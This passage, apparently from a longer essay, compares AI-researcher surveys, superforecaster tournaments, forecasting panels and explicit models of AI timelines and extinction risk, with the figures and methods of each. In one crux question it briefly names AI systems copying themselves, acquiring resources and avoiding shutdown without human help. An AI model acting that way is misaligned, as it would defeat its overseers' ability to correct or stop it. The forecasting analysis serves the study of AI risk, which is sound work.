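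If an official believes that researchers under-react and therefore expects the next survey to give a date earlier than 2042, then by the rule above she should use an earlier date now. She can't work out how much earlier from only three revisions.

### From milestones to extinction

She has even less basis for adjusting the probability of catastrophe. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 12 years earlier, but the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Researchers can apparently expect HLMI sooner without expecting it to be more dangerous.

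The milestones also offer hardly any test of small probabilities. Levermore's list has only four to which respondents gave less than a 10% chance, and none had happened by 2023. If the four were independent, the chance that none would happen was 96% if each had a true chance of 1%, 81% if each had 5%, and 41% if each had 20%. It would take a hundred or more such forecasts to tell reliably whether people who say 5% should be saying 1%. The Putnam result suggests that respondents can be far too confident that AI will not do something soon, but it is one case, and it concerns a capability rather than a risk.

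Extinction also depends on things the milestones don't cover, such as whether people can control very capable systems and how governments respond to early accidents. Publishing at a machine-learning conference is some evidence that a person knows which tasks machines will soon be able to do, but much weaker evidence that they know how governments behave. Levermore found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over a few years also forecast well over decades.

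Even for dates, a good short-term record may not be evidence for one long-term view over another, because people can agree closely about what AI will do next year and still disagree by decades about when HLMI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The second group forecast the year's progress slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

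## AI researchers compared with professional forecasters

Officials who distrust AI researchers' forecasting record can turn to people with a better one, and much of the case for doing so comes from Philip Tetlock's research. Over the two decades to 2003, he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that they did little better than chance and could not beat simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Specialists did hardly better on their own subject than well-read outsiders. He found a few consistently accurate forecasters, known as superforecasters, only in his later tournaments.

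Tetlock's result may not apply to engineers who forecast their own field. His experts had to guess what foreign governments would do. A machine-learning researcher gets experimental results within days, hears what other laboratories are building and has some say in what gets built next. But these advantages mainly help in forecasting what AI will soon be able to do. The parts of the extinction question that depend on governments resemble the subjects on which Tetlock's experts did badly.

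### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 Tetlock, the economist Ezra Karger and their colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included both kinds of forecaster. It ran from June to October and had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Some accounts swap the last two numbers, including a post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. Her own table lists 88 superforecasters who answered the question about AI and extinction, so there cannot have been only 80.

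The tournament's experts worked on several kinds of risk, including nuclear war and pandemics, and only about 30 of them counted as AI experts. Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part. McCluskey saw only some of the other participants but noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. The tournament therefore compares superforecasters with people who have published on AI risk, and only loosely with the conference authors AI Impacts surveys.

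Karger describes the four stages in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first gave forecasts in private. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. In the third stage, the organisers merged these into mixed teams, which debated and revised again. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could update its own once more. Participants had to explain their reasoning throughout and wrote more than five million words.

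The organisers also needed a way to reward good forecasts about 2100 without waiting for the outcomes. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. For questions about dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those whose predictions were closest scored best. Participants could also win cash for explanations that their teammates voted the most useful.

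The table gives the final medians for AI.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

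The AI experts' 3% is close to the 5% that ESPAI respondents gave in 2023 for a catastrophe within a hundred years, especially since the ESPAI question also counts permanent disempowerment. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about a thirteenth of the ESPAI figure. To move from 0.38% to 5%, an official would need evidence about 14 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Some of the difference must come from ESPAI's broader definition, but how much is unknown because nobody asked the superforecasters the ESPAI question.

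(Two other figures from the tournament, 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, sometimes appear as estimates for AI. Karger himself uses them that way at one point in the interview. They are the final medians for extinction from any cause.)

Experts and forecasters both put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, so the experts were not more alarmed about every risk. The geological record offers some guidance on natural causes. The two groups disagreed most about risks with no past frequency to guide their estimates.

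### Four months without agreement

The discussions changed few minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap in percentage points roughly halved, but the experts' figure was still about eight times as high. Karger doubts that even this convergence was real, since the participants influenced each other and the news changed during the discussions.

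Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this stubbornness hard to explain if participants were updating by Bayes' rule. They think it fits better with people looking for confirmation of what they already believe, especially when no result will show them to be wrong. As evidence, they report that those most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. The first finding has another possible explanation, because someone who expects danger only from systems far beyond today's would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

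Participants who did well on reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' opinions, were less worried than the rest. The median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the best-scoring fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the best-scoring fifth of AI experts. If people who predict others' opinions well also predict the world well, that is a reason to prefer the low figures. But the top fifth of AI experts contains only five people. Superforecasters scored higher than the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they had been talking to for years. They were no better at predicting the experts. A newcomer who understood AI very well but didn't know the other participants would have scored badly.

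Both samples may also be unrepresentative. According to reader comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's summary, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had been to an effective altruism meetup, and 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. Karger mentions a bias in the other direction. Three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they thought the risks were not real. If many others stayed away for that reason, the superforecasters' true median is below 0.38%.

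### What they disagreed about

The two groups differed much more about what AI would do to the world than about the technology itself. The median date for an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046 among the experts and 2060 among the superforecasters. The median dates for AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers were 2038 and 2050, respectively. Experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

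After the tournament, the organisers asked participants for the chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI exists by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median had been about nine times the superforecasters' and was now six times, so sharing an assumption about when AGI arrives removed only a small part of the disagreement.

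Even the rise is doubtful. Hadshar reports that superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimates, but notes that the two questions defined extinction differently. The first asked about extinction caused by AI, while the follow-up asked about "human extinction" without naming a cause. In the main tournament, the median estimate of extinction from any cause was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among all experts. Respondents who took the follow-up literally may have been repeating those numbers, in which case the assumption of AGI barely changed their estimates.

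Both groups still put AI first when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. It might not matter much which group an official believed if she had a small budget to allocate, but it would matter more if she had a large one. When the organisers asked about dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks, the superforecasters' final answers put nuclear war ahead of AI.

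### The first scores

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares the accuracy of different groups on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by the middle of 2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

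As in Tetlock's earlier work, individual participants failed to beat simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of the current trend. FRI points out that many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which favors such rules. The median of all participants' forecasts did much better than a typical individual, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule.

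Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
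| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four questions were independent, then by Bayes' rule someone who had trusted both groups equally should now favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four results came from the same advance in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four, and odds of 3 or 4 to 1 are easier to defend.

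The climate questions are a reason for further caution, because the experts again expected faster change than the superforecasters but were less accurate. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual total was 0.01 million. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect a lot from it. If so, the AI experts would have been more accurate than the superforecasters because their field happened to move quickly, not because they understood it better. A handful of questions in two fields is too little evidence to tell whether this is the explanation.

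The correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The short-term scores therefore did not show whose long-term estimates to trust, although FRI had hoped they would. Karger had predicted a muddled result of this kind in the 2024 interview, because people who disagreed about the risk had made similar forecasts for the next few years.

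The next questions resolve in 2030, and the groups disagree more clearly on some of them. Experts gave a 9% chance, and superforecasters 1%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom the organisers chose as judge, would say by then that AGI exists. A "yes" would be strong evidence against the superforecasters' view of the technology, but a "no" would be little evidence against the experts' view, because they also thought a "yes" was unlikely.

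### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The tournament covered so many subjects that participants could spend only part of their time on AI. McCluskey thought its 59 questions spread the discussion too thinly and would have preferred to concentrate on a few central disagreements. In April and May 2023, FRI ran a project closer to what he wanted, with 22 people it chose because they disagreed. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in effective altruism had suggested them.

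The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the start, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 0.10%, and the concerned group's was 25%. After eight weeks, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Six of the concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

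An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This definition is stricter than ESPAI's. The figures are also weak evidence of what superforecasters or AI experts in general think, because FRI picked people from opposite ends of the range of opinion.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the project, found little sign that the groups had misunderstood each other, since each could summarise the other's case well. Their disagreement was also not mainly about the near future. Participants searched for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and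 avoid shutdown without human help. In expectation, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance, though it would raise their estimate of the risk about tenfold, to 1%.

Both groups thought it very likely that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%). Most of their remaining disagreement was about what would happen afterwards, including how long AI would take to move far beyond human abilities, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group's median estimate for the year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the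 future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

Over a thousand years, however, the two groups nearly agreed. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a steep fall in human well-being. A sceptic's 0.12% for this century therefore mostly reflects an expectation that the harm would come later. That figure can reassure an official who cares about the next ten years, but not a philosopher estimating the total risk to humanity's future.

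These disagreements reflected different habits of thought. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Both starting points are priors, and neither group could offer the other much evidence for choosing between them. Assuming slow change works well for most subjects, as the 2025 scores confirm, but it worked badly for the superforecasters on AI benchmarks. The arrival of humans is a precedent for one species displacing others, but those other mammals did not design and train humans to be useful to them, as people do with AI.

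Several sceptics also disliked being seen as unconcerned. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since 2025, FRI has also run LEAP, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as a monthly survey of what experts and the public believe about AI. Because LEAP surveys many of the same people repeatedly, researchers can use it to detect changes of mind, which they can't separate from changes in who responds when they use ESPAI.

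LEAP's experts are a different group from ESPAI's. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. Economists and think-tank staff made up 57% of the experts. They may be better than engineers at judging how quickly firms adopt AI or how governments react to it. But results reported as the views of "AI experts" on the panel are largely the views of people AI Impacts would not have invited to ESPAI. The wave also included 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

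In the eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI, defined as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the median expert's median year was 2050, with a 25% chance of arrival before 2039 and a 25% chance after 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

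The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not come before 2100. For an expert with the median answers, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, around 2057. This is about 15 years later than the 2042 date for HLMI in the 2024 ESPAI, even though HLMI also requires machines to do physical work, and to work more cheaply than people.

Part of the explanation may be that the LEAP question asked when more than half of LEAP panellists would agree that AGI exists, rather than when it would exist. FRI can check this, but the answer depends on who is on the panel at the time and how slowly they concede the point. A panellist who expects AGI in 2040, followed by ten years of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2050. Forecasts of other people's opinions also tend to follow those opinions, so agreement between experts and superforecasters on this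 question is weaker evidence than it looks.

The panel's forecasts for METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete, avoid this problem because METR publishes the measurements. At an 80% success rate, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The panel had expected the record to rise by about two hours in eight months, and most of that increase came in under three weeks. The median expert expected a horizon of eight hours in 2030, superforecasters in 2028 and the public in 2037.

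Superforecasters gave earlier dates than the experts for both AGI and the eight-hour horizon, the reverse of the pattern in 2022. They also seem to be changing their minds faster. FRI asked in the first wave, in the summer of 2025, and again in the eighth how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. It used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About half of the gap between the groups closed over nine months of news, whereas four months of argument in 2022 had brought them very little closer. Superforecasters had given more probability to slow progress, so they had more to revise when progress was fast.

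Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes how FRI describes superforecasters' beliefs. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects to the word "bullish" in connection with the fifth wave, which asked when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting, and argues that the full report is more cautious than FRI's summary. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its advice to read the report before the summary is sensible.

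FRI's highlights from the eighth wave do not include a probability of extinction. They do report that 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. These results can't replace the 2022 figures, because people can expect a good outcome and still give a disaster a 5% or 10% chance, as ESPAI respondents have.

### Metaculus

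The forecasting site Metaculus combines predictions from anyone who wants to enter one. One of its questions used nearly the same threshold as the 2022 tournament, the death of more than 10% of humanity by 2100. According to Alexander, the Metaculus forecast in summer 2022 was a 30% chance of such a catastrophe from any cause and a 6% chance of one caused by AI, compared with 9% and 2.13% among the tournament's superforecasters. (Hadshar lists about 4% for AI on Metaculus, perhaps from another date.) Alexander suspects that the site is especially popular with people who already worry about existential risk.

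A year later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, Metaculus's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe had risen from 6% to 15%. Alexander tried applying the same proportional increase to the superforecasters' estimate, which would raise it from about 2% to 5%. He was not convinced by the result, because that year's news mostly suggested that AGI would come sooner, and people who already expected AGI before 2100 and still thought it safe had little reason to change their estimates. When FRI asked a few tournament participants again in May 2023, most stood by their original figures.

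Superforecasters may not be the most accurate forecasters available. A reader discussing the tournament noticed that Metaculus and Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters, had both done exceptionally well in a 2023 forecasting contest that Alexander ran, and that both gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. Two examples noticed by one reader are very weak evidence. But an official who replaces the researchers' 5% with an estimate from good forecasters still has to choose which forecasters to use, and in 2022 their estimates for the same catastrophe differed by a factor of about three.

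## AI researchers compared with explicit models

An official who distrusts every panel of forecasters can build a model or adopt someone else's. A careful model probably gives a better-informed date for advanced AI than a survey does. A modeller may spend months on the question, while a survey respondent spends a few minutes, and progress up to late 2026 fits the models' earlier dates better than the surveys' later ones. But there is no good reason to think that either gives a better-informed probability of catastrophe, because the models' inputs are also people's guesses.

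### Where simple rules beat experts

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with simple formulas at predicting the same outcomes, such as which prisoners would reoffend after release. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them. William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such comparisons in 2000 and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Experts were clearly better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

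Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that formulas often beat experts even when they weighted the relevant facts equally instead of using the right weights. People are good at knowing which facts matter, but they combine them inconsistently from one case to the next.

These results depend on having past cases. Someone who writes a parole formula can check it against the records of thousands of released prisoners. With equal weights, the researcher doesn't have to estimate how much each fact matters, but still has to know which facts predict reoffending and needs a base rate to turn a score into a probability. There are no past cases of human-level AI arriving or of AI catastrophes, so Meehl's and Dawes's findings give no direct support to a model of either. They do support using formulas for the parts of the problem that have a long record, such as the price of computing power.

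### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated the most influential of these models in 2020. It forecasts transformative AI, roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. As Epoch AI explains, the model treats computing power as the main bottleneck, which replaces a vague question with one about a measurable quantity.

Cotra began by estimating how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system. Since nobody knew, she used several comparisons with biology, which she called "anchors". One was the computation a human brain performs, and another was the computation performed by all animal brains over the course of evolution. She gave each anchor a weight and left 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low. She then projected the growth of "effective compute" by multiplying spending on computation,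 the amount of computation a dollar buys, and improvements in algorithms that let developers do more with the same computation. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is roughly the probability that the available effective compute exceeds the requirement by then.

The median date was 2053. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, traces most of the error to one input. Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, but the later estimate was 200%. Overall, effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. If the requirement is twelve powers of ten above the starting point, closing the gap takes

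12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years, or 12 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years

(Cotra's date was later than the first sum implies because she expected growth in spending to slow down.)

The 30% came mainly from a single paper on image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra lowered that figure because she thought a transformative system would be harder to improve than a narrow one with a clear benchmark. She wrote that she had done very little research on this input and had spent less time on it than on any other main component.

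Later revisions brought the date forward. By 2022, Cotra's own median was 2040. In 2023, Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the model's median to 2043. In 2025, John Crox put updated growth rates into Davidson's version and got 2030. The anchors had attracted most of the ridicule, but Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the most plausible one would barely change the result.

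Holden Karnofsky, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, had defended the method in the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, though he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. But the model was also overconfident about the early end of the range. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now think most likely, partly because Cotra entered some important growth rates as single values rather than ranges.

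### Semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) deliberately ignored almost everything about how AI works. He asked what someone should believe about when AGI would arrive if they knew only that researchers had been trying to build it since 1956 and had not yet succeeded. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as people can.

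His method treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Each failed trial lowers the estimate of that chance. If p is the probability one would have given to success in the first year, and n years have passed without success, the probability of success within the next m years is

m ÷ (1/p − 1 + n + m)

If p is 1 in 300, then after 65 years of failure, the probability of AGI in the 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is 16 ÷ (299 + 65 + 16), or about 4.2%. The probability is 8.9% if p is 1 in 100, and 1.5% if p is 1 in 1,000.

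Davidson also tried counting trials by the amount of research done and by the growth in computing power. Research and computing power have both increased quickly, so these methods count more trials in the next 16 years than counting by calendar time does, and they make AGI more likely. According to Epoch AI, his central estimate after considering all three definitions of a trial is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036.

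The formula is exact, but its result depends mostly on p. Davidson chose the value of p by comparing AGI with other ambitious goals in science and technology, and different comparisons will give a different forecast. The starting year is also open to dispute, since someone who thinks serious attempts began with deep learning in the 2010s would count far fewer failures.

Davidson's model can't take in new evidence about AI systems without becoming a different kind of model. A year like 2023 changes its forecast only by slightly lowering the chance of success, because AGI did not arrive. The forecast is therefore a prior in the strict sense, and an official who used it as her final answer would be ignoring most of the evidence she has.

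### Extrapolating METR's time horizon

To extrapolate METR's time horizon, a forecaster needs a current horizon H₀, a doubling time d and a target. After t months, the horizon is

H₀ × 2^(t/d)

METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months. For models released since 2024, the doubling time is closer to 3.5 months. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours in May 2026, at a 50% success rate, and counts a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000.

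| Target | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | April 2028 | May 2027 |
| One working year | June 2030 | May 2028 |

None of these dates is a forecast of HLMI until someone decides which horizon corresponds to it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call the need to choose a horizon a huge weakness even for forecasting the automation of programming, and they are unsure whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether the doubling time will keep getting shorter, which can lead to vastly different dates.

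The horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, the horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random inside AI companies. A factor of 20 is more than four doublings, which take 15 months at the faster rate and 30 at the slower one. The forecaster who made these estimates had previously expected a factor of only four.

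ESPAI has not included questions about time horizons, so the trend cannot be compared with the survey directly. The LEAP experts, however, forecast a time horizon of 3.4 hours, at 80% success, by the end of 2026. Doubling every seven months from April's record gives almost exactly the same figure, and doubling every 3.5 months gives about eight hours. The record had nearly reached 3.4 hours by May, so the faster trend looks like the better forecast so far.

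### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. In its forecasting model, the modellers estimate how much effective compute an "automated coder" would need, meaning an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers if it had to choose. They then project the growth of effective compute, including the speed-up from partly automated research. They run the calculation many times, with inputs drawn from ranges, to produce a distribution of dates.

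At first, the modellers used METR's time horizon to set the requirement. In August 2026 they added AI companies' revenue and their favourite measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. Lifland and his co-authors also published a simple version of the uplift calculation. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, so the time until an automated coder is

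d × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

where u is today's uplift, U is the uplift an automated coder would provide and d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's estimates were 2, 20 and five months. That makes 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, and a date of May 2028.

The estimate of today's uplift makes a large difference. The table keeps Kokotajlo's other two inputs.

| Today's coding uplift | Basis | Automated coder |
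|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's experiment | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of METR's experiment | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's judgment | May 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff | September 2027 |

METR thinks its experiment's result is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part, a form of non-response bias. Lifland and his co-authors think that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's use of such a staff survey in a risk report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Kokotajlo also chose a longer doubling time than the staff survey suggests, partly in deference to colleagues. An explicit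 model can therefore rely partly on a survey whose sample is much smaller and less independent than ESPAI's.

The modellers also disagree with one another. These were their overall forecasts for an automated coder in August 2026, assuming that companies develop AI as fast as they can.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
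| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

### The November 2026 update

On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an investigation at Anthropic. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks there, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that AI capabilities at the company, measured by well-specified tests, were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

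Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three. A calibrated forecaster will see a result that surprising about once in 25 tries, so one failure does not discredit the model. The failure still matters, because the quantity was important and the forecast covered only three months.

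The new update concentrates on a "superhuman AI researcher", reached roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All of the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Lifland's median had been about 2030. The results by method were:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
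|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in uplift per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Trend in uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

The five methods' agreement to within 18 months is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them share data from one company. The February date also comes from the small minority of runs that the modellers had thought least likely before the METR report. If the speed-up at Anthropic is nearer 1.3 than 2, different runs would match it and the date would be later. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later.

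Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which its co-founder Sam McCandlish called proprietary. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it was hard to say exactly how much. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects very fast progress himself, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks many people are correcting for having ignored earlier evidence.

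The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a more fundamental objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI show much shorter task horizons than the benchmarks do. At OpenAI, the horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario predicts. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has not released comparable figures, while METR's report covers only Anthropic. Neither body of evidence refutes the other, because AI could be improving quickly on tests at one company and slowly on messy work at another.

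The project's record before November was mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75%. The automated-coder forecasts, however, have mostly moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. Repeated moves in one direction raise the same suspicion of under-reaction as ESPAI's HLMI dates, though with a model readers can at least see which inputs changed.

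### Models and surveys on the same question

The fairest comparison is between biological anchors and the researcher surveys, because both forecast very general AI and have several years of history. The table pairs forecasts made at about the same time.

| Made in | Model or modeller | 50% year | Survey | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | Biological anchors | 2053 | Zhang and colleagues | 2060 |
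| 2022 | Cotra's revised view | 2040 | ESPAI | 2059 |
| 2023 | Davidson's version | 2043 | ESPAI | 2047 |
| 2024–2025 | Crox's recalculation | 2030 | ESPAI | 2042 |

The definitions differ. Transformative AI and AGI, unlike HLMI, could arrive while robots are still clumsy, so the models should give somewhat earlier dates even if everyone agreed about the technology. The difference is smallest in the first row, because Zhang and colleagues used a definition of HLMI that is easier to meet.

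None of these events had happened by late 2026, so nobody can score the dates yet, but the forecasts' intermediate predictions are more informative. Effective compute grew much faster than Cotra assumed, and AI met many ESPAI milestones well before the dates given in 2022. Both kinds of forecast were too slow here, which favours the one with the earlier date, and in every row that was the model. The surveys will still have been closer if HLMI takes until 2070. Marking the surveys down for disagreeing with today's forecasts would be circular, since many of those forecasts come from the same models.

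The 2022 row is the strongest evidence that modellers were better informed. Cotra moved her date to 2040 that year, while the survey respondents gave 2059. The respondents moved most of the way toward her date only after ChatGPT came out. But this is one person on one occasion, and Cotra was reconsidering a question she had studied for years.

Some models look no better than the surveys. Davidson estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, less than half the 20% chance of HLMI by 2031 in the 2023 ESPAI forecast, even though AGI is the easier milestone. ESPAI's respondents had two more years of evidence, including ChatGPT, but most of the difference is probably because Davidson chose to leave out the state of the technology.

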